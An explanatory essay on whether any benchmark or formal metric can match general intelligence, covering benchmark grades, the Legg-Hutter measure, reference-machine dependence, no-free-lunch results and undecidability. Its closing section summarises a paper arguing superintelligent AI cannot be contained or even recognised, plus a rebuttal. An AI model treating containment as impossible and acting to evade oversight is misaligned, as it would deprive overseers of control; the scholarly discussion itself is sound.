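# Can any metric of general intelligence match the capability it measures?

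## What a perfect metric of general intelligence would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks, as a person can, rather than one task such as chess or translation. Researchers have devised many tests of how close existing systems come to it. Each test produces a score, which people treat as a sign of the system's general capability because they cannot observe that capability directly. Some hold that mathematics or physics prevents any score from matching it perfectly. Others reply that no useful measure is perfect, and that a test only has to be good enough for the decision at hand.

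The dispute matters in practice because people in the industry now say that AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

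### An exam and a benchmark

A school algebra exam shows how a metric differs from the capability it measures. A student works through twenty problems in two hours without a calculator, and an examiner awards marks by a fixed scheme. The marking scheme is a metric, a rule that turns observed behaviour into a score. In AI, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, is called a benchmark. The student's capability is what they can do across a stated range of problems with stated resources, whether or not this exam shows it. Their score can fall below their capability if they have a fever, or exceed it if they saw the paper the night before.

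The capability stands in for something vaguer, which the examiners would call mathematical ability. Psychologists call such a property a construct, meaning something testers want to measure but cannot observe, so they have to infer it from performance. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) counts intelligence, motivation and even gravity as constructs. Burden points out that universities rely on entrance tests because they expect the results to predict how applicants will do later. Specifying the tasks and the resources turns a construct into a definite capability, though people may still disagree about whether that capability is what they had in mind.

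Burden uses mazes to show how a score can change when the capability doesn't. One evaluator reports the share of test mazes that a system solves, and another reports the largest maze that it solves reliably. If someone swaps half of the mazes for easier ones, the share goes up, but the largest maze stays the same size because the system hasn't changed.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens AI benchmarks to student exams and gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019. The system sees a few example grids of coloured squares and has to produce a new grid that completes the pattern. The puzzles are meant to measure flexible reasoning and the ability to pick up skills that training did not supply, but the score only records completed grids. The computer scientist José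 Hernández-Orallo suggests that the puzzles may test only image recognition, and a model with enough computing power can sometimes generate every possible answer and keep the one that fits best. Exams written for humans have a similar problem. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute warns that a machine with a good exam score may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

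Capability also depends on the resources the system may use while it works. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) divides this resource budget into compute, memory, number of samples or episodes, clock time and calls to outside tools. The budget can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, places the system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% there with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It makes little sense to ask which figure is the model's true score until someone fixes the budget.

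With the budget fixed, Majumdar writes the quantity of interest as an average:

G(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here A is the system, B is its budget, and τ is a task drawn at random from the task distribution, which is the list of possible tasks and their weights. Π is the system's performance on that task, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over all such draws. A benchmark score estimates G from the small number of tasks written for the benchmark.

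### Four grades of agreement

"The metric agrees with the capability" can mean several things. Write c(A) for the capability of system A and m(A) for its score. From the most demanding to the least, the agreement can take these forms:

1. Equal differences. Equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in capability, so that a rise from 20 to 30 marks the same gain as a rise from 70 to 80. A metric of the form m = a·c + b, with a positive, has this property. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way.
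2. Order match. For every pair of possible systems A and B, m(A) is greater than m(B) exactly when c(A) is greater than c(B). The gaps may stretch or shrink.
3. Threshold match. For one stated level of capability there is a pass mark that every system at or above the level reaches and every system below it misses. Within each of the two groups the ranking may be wrong.
4. Correlation among existing systems. Across the systems that people have built so far, higher scores tend to go with higher capability. Exceptions may occur, and nothing follows about systems that nobody has built.

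Three imaginary systems, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are enough to distinguish the grades. In this example, no other systems can exist, and general intelligence begins at a capability of 30, which only Cedar reaches.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Strongest grade met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 20 | 40 | |
| Test 1 | 25 | 45 | 85 | Equal differences |
| Test 2 | 30 | 60 | 70 | Order match |
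| Test 3 | 45 | 35 | 80 | Threshold match |
| Test 4 | 20 | 60 | 55 | Correlation |

Test 1's score is twice the capability plus five, so differences in score are proportional to differences in capability. Test 2 ranks all three systems correctly, but the gaps between its scores are badly misleading. Birch scores 30 points more than Ash with only 10 more capability, while Cedar scores 10 points more than Birch with 20 more capability. Test 3 wrongly places Ash above Birch, but a pass mark of 50 still admits only Cedar. On Test 4, no pass mark can admit Cedar without also admitting Birch, yet the scores correlate with capability at about 0.68, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

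Suppose nobody has built Birch yet. All four tests correctly rank Ash below Cedar, so an evaluator with only those two systems would find no errors in any of the tests. Real evaluators have even less information, because they never see the row marked "Capability".

A metric with order match also has a threshold match at any level, provided the pass mark is set correctly. Conversely, a metric with a threshold match at every level ranks every unequal pair correctly, since some level always separates the two. A match at a single threshold does not guarantee correlation, because if every existing system lies below the threshold, a metric could get the threshold right and still rank all of today's systems wrongly. Correlation comes last because it concerns only a handful of cases and tolerates errors even among those.

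The philosopher Rudolf Carnap sorted scientific concepts into classificatory, comparative and quantitative ones, as Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. A metric roughly needs threshold match to support the first kind, order match to support the second and equal differences to support the third. A metric can have equal differences only if it makes sense to call one gain in capability as large as another. Order match does not require this, and it is the most natural reading of "perfectly aligned". It is still demanding because it must hold for every pair of possible systems, including systems that will not exist for decades and programs that hold stored answers to the test and can do nothing else.

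Defenders of actual benchmarks usually make only the weaker claim that a higher score indicates a more capable system. Burden thinks a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but two systems that both reach 99% may differ in capability if the test contains nothing hard enough to separate them. There is more caution about claiming that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in capability. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* accepts that an unusually careful collection of tasks may be worth having, but cautions against using even that as a ruler.

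### A disputed target

All of this takes for granted that c(A) is something definite. Researchers disagree about what it should be, and four ideas recur:

- Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at a well-educated adult: an AI counts as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as such a person's, and they score it across ten abilities.
- Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose view *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) summarises, understand intelligence as the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments, and gave the idea a formula.
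- Chollet looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, whatever it can already do.
- OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Breadth and level of ability are also separate. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. He writes that the field either reached AGI several years ago or still lacks essential faculties, depending on which dimension a definition stresses.

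*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts these definitions by what each counts as an achievement and concludes that they concern different quantities. The paper then tests one claim against each definition, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only where the definition was based on task performance. It did not pass under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or skill acquisition. Under the economic definition, the result was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Newer models might change some of these results, but the definitions would still concern different quantities.

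A few researchers doubt that general intelligence exists to be measured. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argued that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

Disputes of this kind make the target unclear, which is a different problem from having a clear target that nobody can measure. To tell the two problems apart, we can imagine a complete record of what a system would do on every task under every budget. If two researchers had that record and still disagreed about whether the system is AGI, they would be disagreeing about what the term means. Aguilera Briones interprets the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model this way,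 since people largely agreed on what the model did but argued over whether it counted. If the researchers would agree once they had the record, but nobody can obtain it, they have a measurement problem that a better definition won't solve.

Majumdar's paper criticizes both the meaning of AGI claims and their measurement. Without a stated set of tasks, weights, scoring rule and budget, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning. "Human-level" does not supply one, because humans differ widely in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. Stating the missing items solves this problem, but the complaint about measurement is supposed to hold even then.

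### Impossible in principle, or good enough

Majumdar claims that, even with everything stated, no computable procedure can certify AGI without error, accepting every system that qualifies and rejecting every one that does not. Because this treats AGI as a yes-or-no property, it implies that no computable metric can achieve threshold match over all possible systems. Majumdar argues that the result rules out categorical claims of general intelligence but does not make empirical progress meaningless.

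Other sceptics do not offer a theorem. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that measuring general intelligence "cannot be reduced to simple tests and benchmarks" because general intelligence is an ill-structured problem, one in which nobody can list the possible moves in advance. This argument against simple tests leaves open whether a complicated one could succeed.

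Others build measures while admitting their flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally, which they call one of many possible configurations. They publish the total score but warn that it could mislead, and advise readers to look at the profile of abilities as well. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes tests for requirements covering effectively unbounded sets of cases. It acknowledges that finite testing cannot verify these requirements exhaustively, and uses finite collections of cases as empirical support. David Rein of the evaluation nonprofit METR told Science News that companies' benchmark results reveal little about real-world capabilities but can give reasonable information for comparing one model with another. This defence requires only that benchmarks rank existing models reasonably well.

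*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who wrote in 2012 that the variety of human intelligence makes a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system for AGI "practically impossible", but who still wanted "a common framework for collaboration and comparison of results". These positions are compatible because a framework for comparing results does not have to rank every possible system.

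Much of the dispute arises because people don't say which grade of agreement they mean. People who call a perfect metric impossible tend to have all possible systems in mind, while people who call a benchmark good enough are often thinking of this year's models. A proof that rules out an order match may still allow a threshold match at some particular level, and scores can correlate with capabilities even when both kinds of match fail. So each argument for impossibility, whether from computability or from physics, has to be judged by which grade of agreement it rules out.

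## How the choice of tasks decides the score

A score that covers many tasks depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts. If those choices are arbitrary, two careful evaluators can rank the same systems in opposite orders, and no metric can match both rankings. One possible solution is to include every task that a computer could set and justify the weights mathematically.

### A score over every computable environment

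Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do this. Their formula for the ability to achieve goals in many environments rests on what they saw as the common core of experts' definitions of intelligence. The system under test, which they call the agent, interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the environment produces an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In chess, the observation is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward might come at the end of the game. The agent's universal intelligence is

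Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which fixes the probability of each observation and reward given the history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
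- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. The program runs on a reference machine, a universal computer that the evaluator has chosen for counting program lengths.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program length halves it.

This is a task distribution with environments as the tasks. The weights can't all be equal, because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. IQ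 tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward the same preference for simple explanations.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard's 2009 conference paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that the programs here pose questions rather than answer them. A shorter answer may be better, but a longer program tends to pose a harder question, which arguably should count for more.

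The formula ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit regularities in almost every environment.

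Legg and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can compute K in general. Suppose an evaluator has found a 40-bit program for some environment. To establish that K is 40, they have to rule out about a trillion shorter programs. They can run all of these side by side. Many will stop with the wrong output, but others will keep running, and any of those might eventually stop with the right one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) traces the difficulty to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will halt. The evaluator can lower the estimate of K whenever they find a shorter program, but they have no general way of knowing that the latest estimate is final.

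Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which is a clear concept even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Statisticians can still check for many patterns. Evaluators could also replace K with a computable measure such as Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo used it in an earlier test made of letter sequences. Replacing K changes the weights, but the weights have a defect that would remain even if K were easy to compute.

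### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a hundred in another. Program length depends on the choice of reference machine in the same way.

Suppose only two environments matter. System A earns the full reward of 1 in environment 1 and nothing in environment 2, while system B does the reverse. On the first reference machine, the shortest program for environment 1 is 3 bits long and the shortest for environment 2 is 5 bits long. The second machine is identical except that it swaps those two programs, so entering the code for one runs the other.

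| | K of environment 1 | K of environment 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Second machine | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The second machine can still run everything the first can, so it is just as universal. Systems A and B haven't changed, but A's score has gone from four times B's to a quarter of B's.

Legg and Hutter partly defend their measure with the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed program, so switching machines can't lengthen any environment's description by more than the length of that program. If no description changes by more than c bits, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c, and neither does any system's score.

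The theorem protects a ranking only when the two scores are far apart. One system's score might fall by a factor of 2^c while the other's rises by the same factor, so A is sure to stay ahead only if its score began at more than 4^c times B's. In the example c is 2, so A would have needed more than 16 times B's score. Even if no description changes by more than one bit, the theorem guarantees nothing about two systems whose scores are within a factor of four of each other, and the scores of two competent systems could easily be that close.

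The constant does less harm in prediction by Ray Solomonoff's method, which also gives simpler programs more weight. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. A ranking has no such sequence, so the constant's effect does not shrink. Even for prediction, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cautions that the constants in such guarantees may be large, because they grow exponentially with the number of bits one machine needs to imitate the other.

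Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems and simple reference machines.

### Rigged weights

Hibbard's 2009 paper shows how much a bad or malicious choice of reference machine can affect the score. For any environment and any small positive number ε, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is at least half its value in that environment and exceeds that half by no more than ε.

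We can modify an ordinary machine to favour any environment we choose, such as chess. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs chess. A program that begins with eleven 0s runs whatever follows them on the ordinary machine, and all other programs run for ever without producing anything. Chess now has a K of 1 and a weight of one half. Every other environment is still available, but its program is at least eleven bits longer than before, and the other environments together weigh less than 0.0005. Deep Blue, which scored so badly with an ordinary machine, would now outscore almost anything that played worse chess.

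With less extreme machines, the weight is still concentrated. Hibbard points out that, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the score depends almost entirely on performance in those at or below 100. Most computable tasks therefore have no noticeable effect on the score, even though the measure includes them all.

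Marcus Hutter himself later helped to extend the criticism in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which examined AIXI, a theoretical agent he had designed. AIXI initially weights each environment by its simplicity, revises its beliefs as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, but it achieves the highest possible Υ, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

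Leike and Hutter work with the weights directly. They scale any acceptable set of weights down to a tiny share of the total and give the rest to one chosen environment. The result is still acceptable because every environment keeps some positive weight.

Their Remark 12 has the simplest example. In the chosen environment, one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 for ever, and another leads to "hell", where it is 0 for ever. This environment gets 99.9% of the weight. An agent whose first action leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001, whatever either does afterwards. No agent can score in between, so a test with a pass mark in that range would pass or fail agents on their first action alone.

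Three corollaries apply the same idea to AIXI and its rivals:

- Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes the machine inside AIXI. Some choices bring AIXI's score as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible.
- Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure. For any ε, there are weights under which AIXI scores at most ε while the best score is at least 1 − ε.
- Corollary 15 starts from any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. Some weights place that policy within ε of the top score.

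Corollaries 13 and 15 rely on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a prescribed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. If AIXI starts with these weights, it follows the policy unless the expected reward falls close to zero, so it never finds out whether leaving the policy would really end the rewards. AIXI will therefore perform terribly by the original measure if the prescribed policy is terrible. If the prescribed policy is to do nothing, almost no agent can score higher under the new weights than one that does nothing.

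Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which all policies are equally intelligent if only a fixed number of steps count. The machine combines the agent's actions with random bits, so nothing the agent does affects its expected reward.

Some of these results would change if agents could practise. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will do well on any reference machine if they can first train on sample environments. A few practice rounds would reveal which opening move leads to heaven. But the weights still wouldn't be neutral, because practice would prepare each system for whatever the chosen machine favours. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which include every agent anyone can build.

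### The search for a natural machine

Evaluators could rule out absurd machines, such as a computer with a one-bit command for chess, by requiring a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by counting its internal states and symbols. However, it is difficult to define "natural" without relying on a prior choice of machine.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* makes the most determined attempt to rule out unnatural machines. It begins with a sequence of a million coin tosses. On a simple machine, the shortest program that prints the sequence will almost certainly be about a million bits long. An unnatural machine could print the same sequence when given the single bit 0, and run the simple machine's programs whenever the input starts with 1. Both machines are universal, and the standard theory gives no reason to prefer either. But the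 unnatural machine can imitate the simple one by adding a single bit to each program, while the simple machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the unnatural one. Müller hoped to use this asymmetry to define unnatural machines as the ones that are hard to imitate.

To do this for all machines at once, Müller imagined a random walk. It starts at any universal machine and moves to whichever machine that one imitates when fed random bits. If the walk settled into spending a definite share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine was. Müller proved that it never settles, because there are endless chains of machines in which each one almost always imitates the next, and the walk can follow such a chain and never return. He compares these machines to a computer virus that keeps making slightly modified copies of itself.

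Müller also found a more general obstacle. Relabelling a machine's outputs produces another machine that we have just as much reason to call natural. The walk settles down within some restricted families of machines, but relabelling turns each such family into another that is equally good. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

Requiring that machines can imitate each other with few extra bits doesn't help much either. Leike and Hutter calculate that their dogmatic machine can imitate the original with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is only 10 bits when ε is 0.001. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the original needs a description of the policy it prescribes, which is short for a policy such as doing nothing. They add that the requirement only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine used as the standard of comparison.

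Evaluators also can't avoid choosing a universal machine by averaging over all of them. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proved that, for sequence prediction, weighted averages of this kind form exactly the same class as the predictors that come from single universal machines. Choosing the weights for an average is therefore equivalent to choosing a particular machine.

### A test on sampled programs

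None of this proves that reasonable machines give different results in practice. To look for evidence, Legg and Veness built a working approximation of Υ, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Their method avoids computing K. They generate programs at random, symbol by symbol, run each one as an environment, and average an agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling already favors simple environments. The reference machine was a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which was a crude way to handle the halting problem. They also ran each program with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

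Legg and Veness tested six agents, including one that acted at random, several standard learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. Most of the tests used 10,000 sampled programs. When the agents had 100,000 cycles to learn each environment, their scores followed the order Legg and Veness had expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order.

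Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the positions of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same.

This is some evidence that the rigged machines are untypical, but all the variants were minor modifications of one language. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried. They also expect a different kind of language to favour different skills. A language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. The agents were also fairly easy to compare, since most were general learning algorithms of increasing sophistication.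 The tests did not include a harder comparison, such as one between a system that is better with lists and another that is better with logic.

### Equal weights

If every preference among tasks is suspect, an evaluator might give all tasks equal weight, which is possible with a finite set of tasks but not an infinite one. The no-free-lunch theorem describes the result of equal weighting.

Suppose all sixteen possible sequences of four coin tosses have equal weight, and a system has to predict the fourth toss after seeing the first three. Whatever it sees, two sequences fit, one ending in heads and the other in tails. A system that expects patterns to continue will therefore be right half the time, and so will one that expects them to break, or one that always predicts tails.

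The general theorem has versions for search and for learning. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the version for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. No classifier does better on new items than random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible probability distributions, with each counted as equally likely.

Hibbard proved a counterpart for measures of intelligence, with the full argument in the extended version of his paper (2008). His environments are devices with a finite number of internal states, and a device never enters the same state twice. If all such devices with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a highly intelligent agent and one that acts at random both score 0.5. This is because for every device that gives a reward of 1 at a certain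 moment, there is an otherwise identical device that gives 0 at that moment. An agent cannot tell the two apart until the reward arrives, and it cannot use what it learns because the device never returns to the same state.

The result depends on the strong assumption of equal weights, under which the past contains no information about the future, so intelligence has nothing to exploit. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for search problems. When every problem in a finite set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that every way of reshuffling which inputs go with which outputs in any of its problems also gives a problem in the set. A set that includes a smooth hill, where walking uphill finds the top, would also have to include every scrambled version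 of that hill. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people care about in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

So the theorem allows for general intelligence in a world with regularities, but it implies that a useful test must favour some regularities over others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) stresses that knowing the real world is not uniform does not by itself settle which algorithm will do well. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the particular distribution of problems. Averaging over all possible distributions makes the algorithms equal again, much as averaging over machines did for Young.

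Equal weighting looks like the most impartial choice, but in Hibbard's setting it produces a metric that cannot rank anyone.

### AGI relative to stated tasks

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a stated set of tasks and their weights, a scoring rule and a budget. A system must meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks, and robustness. The simplest to define is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set level of performance with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn according to the weights, where δ is the share of failures the evaluator allows.

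Theorem 6.1 states that the same system can be AGI under one set of task weights and not under another. The proof takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and puts all the weight first on one and then on the other. This proves the theorem, but a single-task distribution is an odd basis for judging generality. A pocket calculator would count as general if arithmetic were the only task. A defender of general intelligence could answer that only varied distributions should count, and Majumdar allows claims about a restricted class of distributions as long as they specify the class.

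Theorem 6.2 shows that a large enough change in the task distribution can undo AGI status. Majumdar's proof takes one task that the system fails and mixes it into the distribution with weight η, scaling everything else down to make room. Breadth is guaranteed to fail if η is larger than δ, so the theorem covers only shifts above a certain size. The paper's abstract claims that "arbitrarily small perturbations" are enough, which doesn't follow from the theorem. If that claim were right, it would be a problem even for an evaluator who stated the weights, because nobody can state realistic weights with perfect precision.

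Suppose that the rules allow failures on 5% of tasks by weight, and that the system fails on 3%. After the shift, its failure rate is

0.03 × (1 − η) + η = 0.03 + 0.97η

This exceeds 0.05 only if η is greater than 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1%. Any smaller shift of this kind leaves the system's breadth intact. Even the most damaging shift, which moves weight only from tasks the system passes to tasks it fails, would have to move more than 2% of the total weight. Only a system that fails tasks carrying exactly 5% of the weight can lose its status as broad through an arbitrarily small change.

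Two per cent is still not much. On a benchmark of 1,000 equally weighted tasks with 30 failures, someone could revoke the system's status by adding 22 tasks that it fails. A narrow pass therefore means little if the choice of tasks is in dispute. The remedy is to report how far the system is from the limit, which shows how large an error in the weights can be without changing the verdict.

Theorem 6.4 covers every possible weighting of a finite list of tasks. A system's lowest possible weighted average equals its score on its worst task, because an evaluator can put all the weight on that task. For example, a system that scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 averages about 0.74 under equal weights, but 0.2 if all the weight is on the last task.

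Majumdar concludes that AGI cannot be defined as exceeding a fixed average under all weightings, but the formula supports only a weaker conclusion. A system that exceeds the required level on every task in the list will exceed it under every weighting, and the theorem does not rule out such a system. The standard is therefore coherent, though severe, especially for a long and varied list.

If one system does better than another on every task in a finite list, it ranks higher whatever the weights. The choice of weights can affect their ranking only when each system does better than the other on at least one task.

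However, Leike and Hutter prove in their Theorem 18 that, over all computable environments, no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. At the first point where two policies act differently, one environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the second's, and another environment does the opposite. An evaluator can put nearly all of the weight on either environment. So for any two systems that ever earn different rewards, some weights place the first ahead and others place the second ahead. This applies to every such pair, not just to specialists like those in the two-environment example, and it rules out an order match that holds regardless of the tasks and their weights.

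### Choosing tasks openly

One response is that nobody needs such a match, because people want to know how a system will perform in the world they live in, and a stated, realistic task distribution is enough for that. Hibbard argued similarly in 2009 that the key to a useful measure is how its weights abstract from our world. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world. Legg and Veness suggest that if the reference machine has to be complex, it should resemble reality, so that the chance of meeting a given challenge in the test reflects the chance of meeting it in life. They used a simple machine partly because a realistic one would be far harder to develop.

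In a later book, Hibbard warns that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which starts with no special knowledge of Earth. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but those environments don't matter to a passenger, so a score that counted them would be less useful to that passenger.

Listing the tasks also avoids the problem with K, because an evaluator who writes down the weights doesn't have to derive them from the lengths of shortest programs. If the list is finite and the scoring rule and budget are also fixed, the capability in question is the weighted average over the whole list, so a metric that reported this average exactly would have an order match by definition. Obtaining the average may be slow or expensive, and testing only a sample of the tasks adds uncertainty, but the dependence on weights no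 longer prevents a match.

Realism alone does not settle which tasks to include or how much weight to give each. Suppose that one system scores 0.9 on programming and 0.5 on translation, while another scores 0.7 on both. The first leads if programming has more than half of the weight, and trails if it has less. Weights on human abilities, such as the equal ones that Hendrycks and colleagues use, involve the same kind of decision. Publishing the weights before seeing the results prevents evaluators from choosing a set that favours the system they prefer, but it doesn't make one set right for everybody. A software company and a translation agency could each publish sensible weights and correctly rank these two systems in opposite orders.

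## Whether a program can decide if a machine is generally intelligent

An evaluator who has stated the tasks, weights, scoring rule and budget still has to find out which systems qualify. Several papers argue that no program could do this without error, because such a program would also have to solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

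The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This problem also prevents evaluators from computing K, since a program that has been running for a year might still finish later.

Turing's proof starts from the assumption that a program, Checker, can always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We can then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own code as input. Contrary loops forever if Checker outputs yes and halts if Checker outputs no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore loops if Checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if Checker predicts that it will loop. Checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

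In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute. His theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For example, "answers every arithmetic question correctly" is semantic, but "contains fewer than a thousand lines" is not.

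To apply the theorem to intelligence, suppose that a program called Judge reads the code of any program and correctly reports whether it is generally intelligent. Suppose also that intelligence depends only on inputs and outputs, that some program G has it, and that a program which never answers anything lacks it. We want to know whether a program P halts on an input x. We write a wrapper, W, which does the following whenever it receives a question:

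1. It runs P on x and throws away the result.
2. It passes the question to G and returns G's answer.

If P halts on x, W gives the same answers as G, so W is intelligent. If P runs forever, W never reaches the second step or gives an answer, so it isn't intelligent. Judge's output for W would therefore show whether P halts on x. No program can determine this in every case, so Judge cannot exist.

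P might take a trillion years to halt. W would then take a trillion years to answer its first question, and by the theorem's standards it would be as intelligent as G.

### An unnoticed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), which is mainly about safety, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known use of this reasoning in the debate about AI. They imagine a procedure that decides whether a program will harm people, and give it a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then carries out a harmful command. This program does harm only if the computation halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem.

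They then add a second lesson, that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They argue that displaying superintelligence is a non-trivial property, so Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. The Max Planck Society told the public in its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that the researchers had demonstrated this. The paper gives the point one paragraph and no separate proof. It also states Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering every non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). For example, having exactly ten internal states is a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by counting the states.

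Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs. They accept that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, works for applications such as train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. They therefore think the restrictions needed for verification would make it useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

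### Particular programs

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks of the paper's publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes what follows from it. No procedure works for every program, but engineers study particular programs and can often predict their behaviour. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

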